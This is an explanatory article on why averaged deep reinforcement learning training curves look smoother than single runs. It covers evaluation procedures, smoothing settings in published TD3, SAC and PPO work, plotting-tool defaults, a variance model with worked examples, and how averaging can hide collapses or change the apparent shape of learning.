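# How averaging over seeds and evaluations makes deep RL training curves look smoother than single runs

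## What is a training curve, and how is it produced?

A training curve is a graph of how well a reinforcement learning system performs as it trains. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. The horizontal axis counts the steps of experience so far, and the vertical axis gives a score. Researchers usually compare algorithms by drawing one line for each, and the lines tend to climb fairly steadily and then level off.

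A single training run seldom looks that smooth. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the TD3 algorithm for five million steps and plotted its progress on the same task in two ways. One line shows the usual mean over ten runs, with further smoothing. The other shows one run without averaging or smoothing, and it has large drops and recoveries throughout. The smoothness of the usual curve comes from how people plot it.

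### Agents, runs and seeds

The agent is the program that learns and acts. At each time step it observes the state of its environment (for example, the angles and speeds of a robot's joints), picks an action and receives a reward. The policy, here a neural network, is the function that chooses an action based on the state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a reset until the robot falls or time runs out. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

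The return plotted in a training curve is normally slightly different from the one the agent optimises. The agent optimises a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced TD3, defines return this way. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99^100, or about 37%, of an immediate one. The plotted score is normally the plain sum of rewards. For example, *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) labels its scores "total undiscounted return".

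In the standard test tasks, simulated robots must learn to move forwards. The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, usually through an interface called Gym (now Gymnasium). HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, Hopper a single jumping leg, Walker2d a two-legged walker that moves in a plane, Ant a four-legged body and Humanoid a roughly human one. In Ant, the policy sets eight motor commands at every step. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the Ant reward as forward speed plus a bonus for staying in a healthy posture, minus penalties for effort and contact forces. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps. If a Hopper falls, its episode ends early and it earns no reward for the remaining steps, so a small fault in a policy can lose most of the return.

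Scores are not comparable between tasks. In the 2023 experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, TD3 averaged about 10,600 on HalfCheetah after one million steps, 3,900 on Ant and 3,200 on Hopper. A drop of 1,000 points is therefore minor on HalfCheetah, where it is about 9% of the average score, but serious on Hopper, where it is about 31%.

A run is one complete training of one agent from scratch. It starts with random network weights, then draws more random numbers to vary the robot's starting position or add noise to its actions. The seed is the number that initializes these random generators, so changing it produces a different run from the same code on the same task. Small early differences between runs can grow because the agent learns from data that its own behaviour generates. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues used ten seeds, meaning ten independent runs, and the seeds covered both the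 simulator and the initial network weights.

Five algorithms appear very often in this literature. DDPG (2015) trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return to expect after a given action in a given state. Training shifts the actor's actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. DDPG's critic tends to overestimate returns, so TD3 (2018) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds a little noise to the actions in the critics' learning targets. SAC (2018) also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, but its policy samples actions from a probability distribution, and its training objective includes a bonus for keeping some of that randomness.

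DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, which learn from a store of past experience, much of it gathered by older versions of the policy. TRPO (2015) and PPO (2017) are on-policy. They collect a fresh batch of experience with the current policy, update the policy and throw the batch away. TRPO explicitly limits how far one update may move the policy. PPO gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the objective so that large changes to the policy bring no extra gain.

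### Test episodes or training episodes

The score on the vertical axis can come from evaluation episodes or training episodes. Evaluation gives a cleaner measurement. The experimenter pauses training, runs several test episodes with the current policy without updating it, and averages the returns. Plotting the returns of the episodes the agent learns from requires no extra simulation, because they are already in the training log.

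Fujimoto and colleagues (2018) trained for one million steps per run and evaluated every 5,000 steps, over ten episodes each time. That makes 200 evaluations and 2,000 test episodes per run. If every test episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, testing takes two million simulated steps, twice as many as training. The horizontal axis of the training curve doesn't include these test steps.

But training returns do not measure quite the same thing, partly because they reflect how the agent performs while it explores. TD3 adds random noise to every action during training and removes it for evaluation. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2024) likewise trains on the behaviour of a perturbed policy and evaluates the unperturbed one. Optimistic Actor-Critic, the algorithm of Ciosek and colleagues, deliberately separates the two policies. It explores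 with one that favours actions whose value is uncertain, and is evaluated on the average action of a more cautious one.

One experiment in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) uses a simulated video recommender. The agent trains on feedback from one model of user behaviour and is evaluated on rewards from another, so its training and evaluation returns would not share a scale.

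A subtler difference is which policy earned the return. TD3 updates its critics after every time step and its actor after every second one. The actor therefore changes 500 times during a 1,000-step training episode, so no single policy earned that episode's return. Fujimoto and colleagues made this point in 2023 when they proposed keeping the policy fixed for several episodes at a time to evaluate it. A running mean over the last 100 full-length episodes combines many more policies, since it covers 100,000 training steps and about 50,000 successive versions of the TD3 actor. PPO and TRPO keep the policy fixed while they collect a batch, so they mix fewer policies, but a mean over 100 episodes will usually still span several batches.

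Experiments by Wu and colleagues, from July 2026, illustrate how much scatter a smoothed training-return curve can hide. They simulated an agent with optical components in place of ordinary neural networks and trained it with a PPO-style method. On the Ant task, the agent's best mean over 100 consecutive episodes was 5,240, while individual returns scattered around their local average with a standard deviation of 883. After the agent first reached a return of 5,000, about 6% of later episodes had returns below 2,500. The main comparison shows only smoothed lines, and the raw returns are in the supplement. Even the raw returns don't show why a given episode scored low, because exploration noise, an awkward starting position and a real decline in the policy all look alike in a training log. Separate test episodes remove the exploration noise, and averaging over enough of them evens out the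 effect of starting positions.

### The procedure and its four numbers

For curves that come from evaluations, Fujimoto and colleagues set out the usual procedure in 2023 with four settings: N_freq, N_episodes, N_seeds and N_window. As an algorithm it runs like this:

1. Start a run from one seed, and pause training after every N_freq steps.
2. At each pause, play N_episodes test episodes with the current policy and record their mean return. This is one evaluation score.
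3. Repeat the whole training with different seeds until there are N_seeds runs. For each pause, take the mean of the N_seeds scores.
4. Replace each of these means by the average over a window of N_window neighbouring evaluations, and join the results into a line.

Their own TD3 figure used 10 seeds, an evaluation every 5,000 steps, 10 test episodes per evaluation and a smoothing window of 10 evaluations. Each run lasted five million steps, which gives 1,000 evaluations. Away from the ends of the curve, each plotted point is the mean of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 test episodes. Those episodes come from 100 different policies, because the window covers ten successive versions of the policy in each of the ten runs. The single-run curve uses one seed and no smoothing (N_seeds = N_window = 1), so each of its points is the mean of ten test episodes from one policy.

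The number of policies averaged matters more than the number of episodes. Suppose the experimenter tests an unchanged policy ten times. The returns differ because the starting states differ, and their mean is a better estimate of how good that policy is. Averaging over episodes reduces only measurement error. Averaging over seeds or neighbouring evaluations also reduces this error, but it combines policies that may differ in quality, so it also smooths out any real rises and falls in performance. How much of this real variation remains visible in the curve depends on whether the runs dip at the same time and how long each dip lasts.

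N_freq, the interval between evaluations, involves no averaging, but it determines how many training steps the window covers. Ten evaluations cover 50,000 steps at an interval of 5,000, but only 10,000 steps at an interval of 1,000. The interval also limits what any curve can show, smoothed or not, because a policy can collapse and recover between two evaluations without affecting the curve.

The four numbers leave out some choices, such as whether the window is centred on the plotted point or trails behind it. A trailing window delays the line. With 100 equally weighted evaluations, the data behind a point are on average 49.5 evaluations old, so a sudden improvement or collapse appears as a gradual slope. With either kind of window, neighbouring points share most of their data. If the window covers ten evaluations, nine of them also go into the next point.

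The order of the averaging steps does not affect the line, because each step is a plain mean over equal numbers of scores. It can affect the width of the shaded band around the line, which depends on whether the spread between runs is measured before or after smoothing.

The choice of starting states is another setting of this kind. To reduce variation, Saglam, Cicek and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Robust Experience Sharing for Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, create a new test environment with the same fixed seed for every evaluation in a run, so the robot always starts from the same ten positions. In a deterministic simulator, an unchanged deterministic policy would get exactly the same score each time, so any change in a single run's scores would have to come from the policy. However, the score covers only those ten starting positions.

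### Settings in published work

The table lists the settings used for six sets of curves. Saglam and colleagues plot results for DASE, a method in which several agents learn from a shared store of experience. Corcoll and colleagues train their recommender with A2C, an older on-policy algorithm related to PPO.

| Source | Curve | Evaluation every | Episodes per evaluation | Seeds | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
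| Fujimoto and colleagues | TD3, 2018 | 5,000 steps | 10 | 10 | "smoothed uniformly", no window given |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Optimistic Actor-Critic, 2019 | not stated | not stated | 5 for the DDPG baseline, otherwise not stated | mean of the last 100 data points |
| Saglam and colleagues | DASE, 2022 | 1,000 steps | 10 | 10 | window of 25 evaluations |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | TD3, 2023 | 5,000 steps | 10 | 10 | window of 10 evaluations |
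| Wu and colleagues | Optical agent and baseline, July 2026 | no separate tests; returns from training | does not apply | baseline: one run, the best of several | exponential average, factor not given |
| Corcoll and colleagues | A2C recommender, 2026 | about 10,000 steps | 100 | 3 | none |

The windows are hard to compare because the papers evaluate at different intervals and train for different numbers of steps. The 25 evaluations in the DASE paper span 25,000 steps, while the ten in the 2023 TD3 figure span 50,000. But the DASE window covers a larger share of its run, 2.5% of one million steps compared with 1% of five million. Each point on a DASE curve averages 2,500 test episodes, compared with 1,000 on the 2023 TD3 curve and 300 on the recommender curve.

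This conversion is impossible for Optimistic Actor-Critic, because a data point could stand for any number of steps. Ciosek and colleagues describe the 100-point average as "the convention of SAC", and they built their code on the official SAC implementation. In the original 2018 SAC paper, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues describe five runs with one test episode every 1,000 steps. If Ciosek and colleagues kept that interval, their window covers 100,000 steps, which is a tenth of a one-million-step run and twice the span of the 2023 TD3 window. In the original 2017 PPO paper, John Schulman and colleagues compared training objectives by scoring each run on the mean return of its last 100 training episodes, rather than on separate test episodes.

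The two papers from 2026 take opposite approaches. Corcoll and colleagues plot "unsmoothed mean returns across the three seeds", so their curves average over seeds and test episodes but not over neighbouring evaluations. Their headline scores do average over neighbouring evaluations. Each is a mean over the last 25 of 100 epochs, which covers 7,500 test episodes across the three runs. This seems sensible, because the figure is there to show change over time and the headline score needs the extra averaging. However, their task is very different from locomotion, with sessions of at most 30 recommendations, so their curves don't show what an unsmoothed Ant curve would look like.

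Wu and colleagues smooth a curve of training returns with an exponential moving average. Each new value is α times the latest return plus (1 − α) times the previous smoothed value, where α lies between 0 and 1. An episode's influence shrinks by the factor 1 − α with every later episode. At α = 0.5 the curve would follow individual episodes closely, while at α = 0.01 it would hardly react to one. Their definition doesn't include a value for α, so a reader cannot tell how heavily the curve is smoothed.

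Their baseline, an ordinary neural network with a matching number of parameters, appears in the main figure as a single run rather than a mean over runs. They chose the run with the best 100-episode average from several, which they say was meant to favour the baseline, and they show the other seeds in the supplement.

Smoothing is clearly the least fully reported detail in these six papers, though six are too few to count as a survey. The 2018 TD3 paper reports everything except the size of the smoothing window. Ciosek and colleagues give the window size, but not the evaluation interval needed to convert it to steps. Wu and colleagues give a smoothing formula but leave out the value of its one parameter. Saglam and colleagues state all four numbers, but the window size of 25 appears in an appendix, and their captions mention only "a sliding window". Someone who looks only at the figure and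 its caption, as most readers will, would learn the number of seeds and little else. Four of the six papers state both the number of test episodes and the evaluation interval.

### Smoothing that comes with the software

Many curves pass through plotting tools that smooth them by default. TensorBoard, Google's dashboard for monitoring training, sets its smoothing slider to 0.6 by default. The slider sets the weight on the previous smoothed value in an exponential moving average, so 0.6 corresponds to α = 0.4 in the formula above, with a correction for the first few points. TensorBoard also draws the raw values as a faint line behind the smoothed one, which may remain in a screenshot but is often missing from a redrawn figure.

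In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning algorithms, the mean episode reward in the training log is by default the average over the last 100 training episodes. TensorBoard smooths these averages again at its default setting, and moving its smoothing slider to zero removes only this second smoothing. The library also has a separate evaluation routine, which by default runs five test episodes at a time with deterministic actions. Its results are single-run scores with no running mean.

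Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library, doesn't smooth curves by default. Its plotting command uses a window of one, so no point is averaged with its neighbors. The default performance measure, however, depends on the algorithm. The command plots returns from separate test episodes if the log contains them, as it does for DDPG, TD3 and SAC. Otherwise it plots training returns, as it does for PPO and TRPO. A user who plots SAC and PPO on the same axes with the default settings is therefore comparing test scores without exploration noise to training scores that include it.

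## How much does each averaging step smooth the curve?

A simple statistical model splits the variation in a score into parts, which lets us calculate the effect of averaging over seeds, neighbouring evaluations and test episodes. Averaging over neighbouring evaluations, or window smoothing, does the most to smooth the line. It needs no extra data, but it usually does little to improve the estimate of the algorithm's average performance.

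### A model of one score

Take the score from one evaluation of one run, and write it as a sum of four terms:

score = trend + run effect + instability + evaluation noise

- The trend is the average score at that point in training over all the runs the algorithm could produce. The averaged curve is an estimate of it.
- The run effect is a lasting difference between this run and the trend. For example, a robot that has settled on a slow gait may stay below the trend for the rest of training. The variance of this term across runs is A.
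- Instability is a temporary rise or fall in the policy's true performance around the run's usual level. Its variance is B.
- Evaluation noise comes from testing on a finite number of episodes. If an unchanged policy's returns have variance V from one episode to the next, the mean of E episodes has a noise variance of V/E.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The derivation needs only the rule that the mean of n independent quantities with equal variance has 1/n of that variance, and therefore 1/√n of the standard deviation.

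Now average over S seeds and a window of W evaluations. The plotted point contains S different run effects, so they contribute A/S. Window smoothing doesn't reduce this term, because all W scores from one run share the same run effect. The point also contains SW instability terms and SWE test episodes, which gives

variance of a plotted point = A/S + B/(SW) + V/(SWE)

This result assumes that the three random terms are independent of each other and that the runs are too. It also assumes that instability and evaluation noise are independent from one evaluation to the next, that the three variances stay constant, and that the trend is roughly straight across the window. The least realistic assumption is independence between neighbouring evaluations.

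The formula is standard in generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to separate the sources of error in test scores. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies a version of it to reinforcement learning, with different test maps in place of neighbouring evaluations.

### Why windows smooth so strongly

The variance of a plotted point measures how far the line could lie from the trend, but not how smooth the line looks, because an error that neighbouring points share moves the whole line up or down without making it rougher. Smoothness depends on the change from one point to the next, so this section defines a curve's jaggedness as the standard deviation of that change, leaving out the trend.

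In a single-run curve, the run effect is the same at both evaluations, so it cancels out of the change between them. That change is the difference between two independent sets of instability and noise, so its variance is 2(B + V/E).

When a moving window advances by one evaluation, the newest score enters and the oldest drops out, so the plotted value changes by

(newest score − dropped score) / W

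The variance of this change is 2(B + V/E)/W², and averaging over S runs divides it by S. Therefore

jaggedness = √(2(B + V/E)) / (W√S)

Averaging over ten seeds reduces jaggedness by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, while averaging over a window of ten evaluations reduces it by a factor of 10. One factor of √10 in the window's effect comes from ordinary averaging, and the other comes from the overlap between neighbouring windows. The second factor would disappear if the experimenter plotted only every tenth point, because no two windows would then overlap.

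### A worked example

Suppose the standard deviations are 900 for the run effect, 800 for instability and 600 for a single test episode, with ten episodes per evaluation. Then A = 810,000, B = 640,000 and V/E = 36,000. The table gives the jaggedness and the standard deviation of the level (the square root of the variance of a plotted point).

| What each point averages | Jaggedness | Standard deviation of the level |
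|---|---|---|
| One run, 10 episodes | 1,163 | 1,219 |
| One run, 100 episodes | 1,135 | 1,206 |
| One run, 10 episodes, window of 10 | 116 | 937 |
| Ten runs, 10 episodes | 368 | 385 |
| Ten runs, 10 episodes, window of 10 | 37 | 296 |
| Ten runs, 100 episodes, window of 10 | 36 | 296 |

With ten seeds and a window of ten, jaggedness falls by a factor of 31.6, but the uncertainty of the level falls by a factor of only 4.1. On a graph with a vertical axis from 0 to 6,000, a typical change of 1,163 is about a fifth of the height. Averaging reduces that change to 37, which is 0.6% of the height, or roughly the thickness of the line.

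Run effects make up 92% of the variance that remains in the averaged curve. An infinitely wide window would therefore lower the standard deviation of the level only from 296 to 285, while using 40 seeds instead of ten would halve it to 148. However, each seed requires a complete training run, and it would take 100 runs to match the tenfold cut in jaggedness that a window gives without any extra runs.

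The chosen values are plausible for TD3. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues reported standard deviations between runs of 859 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Ant, though only 115 on Hopper. In 2023, they gave a 95% confidence interval of ±758 for TD3's mean on Ant after five million steps, from ten runs. If they used the usual 1.96 standard errors, single runs had a standard deviation of about 1,220, close to the total in the example. These figures don't show how much of the total comes from lasting differences between runs and how much from instability, so the 800 is only illustrative.

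The division affects the level much more than the jaggedness. If run effects were as small as the Hopper figure, the level's standard deviation would fall by a factor of 9.2, from 830 to 90. In general, this factor lies between √S, when run effects dominate, and √(SW), when there are no run effects. Jaggedness falls by a factor of W√S in every case.

An experiment with small neural networks shows the effect of averaging over seeds alone. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained 50 agents on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, using DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each available action. The curve of the agent with the median average return varied considerably more from step to step than the mean of all 50, as the model predicts, since averaging 50 independent runs should reduce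 jaggedness by a factor of about 7.

The same calculation works for the exponential averages in plotting software. With weight α on the newest score, smoothing multiplies jaggedness by α/√(2 − α). TensorBoard's default of α = 0.4 divides jaggedness by exactly √10, so one run at the default setting looks as smooth as the unsmoothed mean of ten runs. In the example, both curves have a jaggedness of 368, but the level of the single run has a standard deviation of 989, compared with 385 for the mean of ten.

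Published settings differ widely by this measure. Corcoll and colleagues average over three seeds and use no window, which reduces jaggedness by a factor of 1.7. Saglam and colleagues use ten seeds and a 25-evaluation window, which reduces it by a factor of 79. Ciosek and colleagues use a 100-point window, which reduces it by a factor of 100 before any averaging over runs. These factors assume independent scores, so the two large ones are probably too high.

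### The variation that survives

Smoothing leaves slow bumps in the line. In the example, two points ten evaluations apart share no scores, and the typical change between them is 116, about three times the change between neighbours. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of prediction, where averages over time are much smoother than the raw errors but drift like a random walk. The statistician Eugen Slutsky showed in 1927 that moving averages of random numbers can produce convincing waves. A gentle dip in a smoothed training curve may therefore be leftover noise, even if it looks like a phase of learning.

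Averaging also makes the curve go down much less often. Suppose the trend climbs 5,000 points over 200 evaluations, or 25 points per evaluation. If the random terms follow a normal distribution, 49% of the steps in the single-run curve go down, and the climb is visible only over longer stretches. In the averaged curve, about a quarter of the steps go down, mostly by a few dozen points.

The number of runs needed for a smooth curve depends on the size of the signal as well as the noise. Hutter's model is an extreme case. The error at each step of a run is either 0 or 1, so a single run has "no proper learning curve at all". As learning proceeds and errors become rare, it takes more and more runs to get a clear curve.

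### When more test episodes help

Testing with 100 episodes per evaluation instead of ten reduces the jaggedness of the example's single-run curve by only 2%, although a run with 200 evaluations then needs 20,000 test episodes instead of 2,000. Even with infinitely many episodes, the jaggedness would be 1,131, because most of the change between evaluations comes from changes in the policy itself. Extra episodes help when V/E is large compared with B. With one episode per evaluation, the jaggedness would be 1,414, so it is worth using ten instead of one.

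Reveron-Fonseca measured evaluation noise directly by retesting saved policies. The agents had to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world that they could only partly see. There were 30 training runs for agents with memory and 30 for agents without it. Every final policy played one episode on each of 64 test maps, then repeated this three times with new random numbers.

For the agents with memory, the noise variance of a single episode was 0.078, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0. Averaging over 64 episodes reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The final scores of the 30 runs had a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so noise accounted for about 16% of the variance between them. For the agents without memory, it accounted for 37%. Testing each policy three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a five-point gap between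 the two types of agent only slightly, from 43 to 36.

Reveron-Fonseca got the opposite result from a different summary of the same experiment, which recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task by scoring above a threshold in two consecutive evaluations. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this outcome, and testing the same policies again changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. A policy close to the threshold can pass or fail because of one or two episodes. For this measure, testing each policy three times cut the number of seeds needed to detect a ten-point gap from 93 to 46.

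These measurements support the claim that seeds matter more than test episodes for a final score, but they do not separate A from B. Each run's final score comes from one saved policy, so a run that is always weak looks the same as one that happened to finish during a dip. A much larger study by Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), has the same limitation. They divided the variance in the scores of SAC variants among tasks, hyperparameter settings, training seeds and test episodes, but included no term for changes over time within a run.

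Kleuker and colleagues' results show that A and V are not fixed properties of an algorithm. When they kept only the best quarter of each method's hyperparameter settings, the shares of variance from seeds and episodes rose. A low A can also mean that every run is equally bad because, as they point out, a method that fails everywhere varies little between seeds.

### What happens between evaluations

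Even a single-run curve leaves out most of the policies that training produces. TD3 updates its policy 2,500 times between evaluations that are 5,000 steps apart. A run of one million steps therefore produces about 500,000 versions of the policy, and the curve shows scores for 200 of them.

If a policy collapses for 1,000 steps and then recovers, evaluations run every 5,000 steps have a one-in-five chance of catching the collapse. A collapse is certain to appear only if it lasts at least 5,000 steps, and one that lasts exactly 5,000 steps appears as a single low point.

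Averaging can hide a drop even when an evaluation catches it. If one of ten runs scores 3,000 points too low at a single evaluation, the averaged curve falls by 3,000/(10 × 10) = 30 points for ten evaluations, which is less than its ordinary jaggedness of 37. If the same run stays down for ten evaluations, the averaged curve gradually falls by 300 points and then recovers as gradually. A single-evaluation drop in all ten runs at once also lowers the curve by 300 points. Drops are therefore visible in the averaged curve mainly if they last a long time or occur in many runs at once.

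At this interval, a window of ten evaluations spans about 25,000 policy updates. Evaluating every 1,000 steps would require a window of 50 evaluations to cover the same 50,000 steps, and the formula then gives a jaggedness of only 7. More frequent testing would reveal more short drops in the single-run curve while making the averaged curve look smoother. But the formula overstates how much noise the longer window removes, because policies 1,000 steps apart are likely to perform similarly.

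### Correlated scores weaken the smoothing

A policy that performs badly at one evaluation may still be performing badly at the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the instability terms at neighbouring evaluations, and suppose it fades to ρ² after two evaluations, ρ³ after three and so on. The variance of the change between neighbouring points is then

single run: 2B(1 − ρ) + 2V/E

averaged curve: [2B(1 − ρ^W) + 2V/E] / (SW²)

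The next table applies these formulas to the example with ten runs and a window of ten.

| Correlation ρ | Jaggedness, single run | Jaggedness, averaged | Reduction factor | Level's standard deviation, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,163 | 37 | 32 | 296 |
| 0.5 | 844 | 37 | 23 | 313 |
| 0.8 | 573 | 35 | 16 | 341 |

The averaged curve is almost equally jagged in all three cases. Averaging reduces jaggedness less when correlation is higher because neighbouring scores in the single run were already more alike. Correlation has a larger effect on how precisely the averaged curve estimates the score level. At ρ = 0.8, averaging ten evaluations reduces the variance from instability only as much as averaging 1.8 independent evaluations would. The slow bumps also grow, and the typical change in the averaged curve over ten evaluations rises from 116 to 223.

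Averaging over runs smooths the curve less when the runs are correlated. Correlation could arise if a schedule lowers the learning rate at the same step in every run, or if all runs reach a difficult stage of the task together. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, the mean of ten has an instability variance of 0.19B, compared with 0.10B for independent runs. At that correlation, adding more runs can never bring the variance below 0.10B, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 253 in the example without a window.

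Reusing the same test conditions, as Saglam and colleagues do with their ten fixed starting positions, has a similar effect. If a policy happens to do well from those positions, the error persists from one evaluation to the next, and averaging over a window does not remove it. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, if the score of the agents without memory is used to estimate performance on new maps, differences in difficulty between maps add about 3.8 percentage points of uncertainty. Adding seeds does not reduce that uncertainty, because all runs share the same 64 maps.

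### Averaging can change the shape of learning

Besides removing random variation around a trend, averaging can produce a trend that no single run follows. Suppose ten runs each jump from a score of 0 to 5,000 in a single evaluation, the first at 50,000 steps, the second at 100,000, and so on up to 500,000. Their mean rises by 500 points every 50,000 steps, although each run only ever scores 0 or 5,000.

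The mean over the ten runs rises like a staircase, by 500 points every 50,000 steps. With an evaluation every 5,000 steps, a trailing average over ten evaluations spreads each rise into a ramp that gains 50 points per evaluation and ends just as the next ramp begins. The ramps join into a straight line over 100 evaluations. Each run made all its progress in a single jump, but a reader who saw only the smoothed curve would naturally conclude that the algorithm learns steadily.

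The mean in this example equals 5,000 times the fraction of runs that have already jumped, so its shape depends only on when the jumps occur. If most runs jump at around the same time, with a few early and a few late, the mean is a smooth S-shaped curve. Ten runs that each improved gradually could produce an identical curve, so we would need to look at the individual runs to tell the two cases apart, no matter how many seeds we averaged.

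The review *Slow or sudden* (2022) traces this problem in psychology to the 1930s, when Isadore Krechevsky argued that researchers could learn about an organism's behaviour only by studying individuals. William Estes gave the classic warning in 1956. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, an article on how people and animals learn categories, he pointed out that infinitely many kinds of individual curve could produce the same mean curve. In the article's example, which closely resembles the ten runs above, people may discover a rule suddenly but at different times, so the group curve changes gradually as more of them learn the rule.

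In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued that group averages hide abrupt learning in many standard animal experiments, and that individual animals often switch suddenly from untrained to trained behaviour. Justin Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion in 2011 and fitted curves to the responses of individual rats. Responding often began late, as an abrupt-learning account would predict, but then increased fairly gradually. A smooth average is therefore not evidence of sudden learning either. *Revisiting Hebb*, a 2026 review of how people learn repeated lists, notes that almost every experiment finds gradual improvement in group data, so it remains uncertain whether individuals learn gradually or suddenly.

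Window smoothing can hide sudden changes in the same way. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* (2016) analyzes 20 subjects who trained over several sessions. The conventional method, which applies a moving window and then averages over subjects, produced a smooth S-shaped curve and removed real breaks in performance between sessions.

The shape can also change when every run improves smoothly. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows that an average of exponential curves tends towards a power function, which changes quickly at first and then has a long, slow tail. Suppose half of the runs halve their distance from the best possible score every 50,000 steps, and the other half do so every 400,000 steps. The mean closes 29% of its remaining distance in the first 50,000 steps, but only 9% between steps 400,000 and 450,000. It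 slows down even though no run has changed its rate, because the fast runs have nearly finished and the slow ones account for almost all of the remaining distance.

Deep reinforcement learning runs reach competence at different times. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, 26 of the 30 runs with memory met the acquisition threshold, between 130,000 and 190,000 steps into a 200,000-step run. Part of this spread is evaluation noise, and the time at which a run crossed the threshold doesn't show how abruptly it improved, so these results are evidence of staggered learning but not of sudden jumps at different times. Patterson and colleagues found a clearer mixture of outcomes in the final scores of 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car. The mean return was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and a smaller group of agents reached about −250.

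When runs collapse at different times, the collapses lower the averaged curve but are harder to see in it. Suppose every run normally scores 5,000 but spends 10% of its evaluations at 1,000, at different times in each run. The mean is 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 4,600. With enough runs, the averaged curve becomes a flat line at 4,600, identical to that of an algorithm whose runs all score 4,600 at every evaluation.

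## What does a single TD3 run look like beside the published curve?

A flat averaged curve can hide runs that occasionally collapse, and it can't show how often they do. Fujimoto and colleagues measured this for TD3 in 2023. In the last million steps of five-million-step training runs, there was roughly a 30% chance after any given evaluation that at least one of the next ten would score at least 50% lower.

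### One algorithm drawn twice

Fujimoto and colleagues published this measurement next to a figure that compares TD3's smooth ten-run average with one jagged, unsmoothed run. They call the averaged version "deceptively smooth and stable". A low score that lasts for one evaluation appears as a thin downward spike in the single-run curve, but the dip in the averaged curve is only a hundredth as deep.

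They had a reason to emphasise instability, because the figure introduces their remedy, which is to save the best policy found so far and use it for testing. They also don't explain how they chose the seed, so the run they picked as an illustration could be unusually bad. The drop rate is better evidence because it uses every evaluation from the last million steps.

### How often the score halves

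The drop rate is the share of evaluations that are followed by a drop of at least x%. An evaluation with score s counts if the lowest score among the next 1, 5 or 10 evaluations is at most (1 − x/100) × s. For example, an evaluation that scores 5,000 counts towards the 50% rate if any of the next ten evaluations, which cover 50,000 training steps, scores 2,500 or below. Fujimoto and colleagues left out the first four million steps so that erratic early learning would not inflate the result.

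One low score can count against all ten of the evaluations before it, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of evaluations are bad. Each run has 200 evaluations in its last million steps, and 30% of that is 60, so an average run must have at least six low scores. Six are enough only if they are at least ten evaluations apart. If any are closer, they count against some of the same evaluations, and it takes more than six to reach 60.

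Suppose that each evaluation has the same independent probability p of being low. The chance that all of the next ten are normal is (1 − p)^10, which must equal 0.7. Therefore

p = 1 − 0.7^(1/10) ≈ 0.035

This gives about seven low evaluations among the last 200, or one every 143,000 steps. A score that has already halved is unlikely to halve again, so a slightly stricter calculation excludes the low evaluations. This raises p only to 3.7%.

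Seven bad evaluations, 3.5% of the total, barely affect the averaged curve. If each has half the usual score, they lower the mean by 1.75%, so a curve that would otherwise level off at 5,000 levels off at about 4,910. If they all scored zero, the mean would fall by 3.5%.

The curve also looks flat. Of the 100 evaluations behind each plotted point, 3.5 are low on average. Random variation in the number of low evaluations moves the point up or down by about 0.9%, and consecutive points typically differ by 0.4%. At a score of 5,000, a 0.4% difference is about 20, or 0.3% of the height of an axis from 0 to 6,000.

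### Short dips or long slumps

Low evaluations may not be independent, since a policy that has just got worse may take several evaluations to recover. The drop rate mainly reflects how often slumps begin rather than how long they last, because ten low scores in a row count only once against an earlier evaluation.

The next table shows how much this matters. It uses a simple model in which a run that is scoring normally has a fixed chance of starting a slump at the next evaluation. The score halves during a slump, slump lengths vary randomly around the given average, and the model leaves out all other variation. Every row has the same 30% drop rate, and the averaged curve again uses ten independent runs and a window of ten.

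| Average length of a slump | Slumps in the last 200 evaluations | Low evaluations in the last 200 | Averaged curve lowered by | Typical deviation of a plotted point | Typical change between neighbouring points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 evaluation | 7 | 7 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 evaluations | 7 | 14 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 5 evaluations | 7 | 37 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 0.8% |

If slumps last five evaluations on average, a run spends almost a fifth of its time at half its normal score. The averaged curve is 9% too low and has slow bumps, but neighbouring points still differ by less than 1%, so the line has no visible spikes. You couldn't see the difference in the rates for shorter windows either, because the chance of a halved score within the next five evaluations is about 16% in the first row and 17% in the last.

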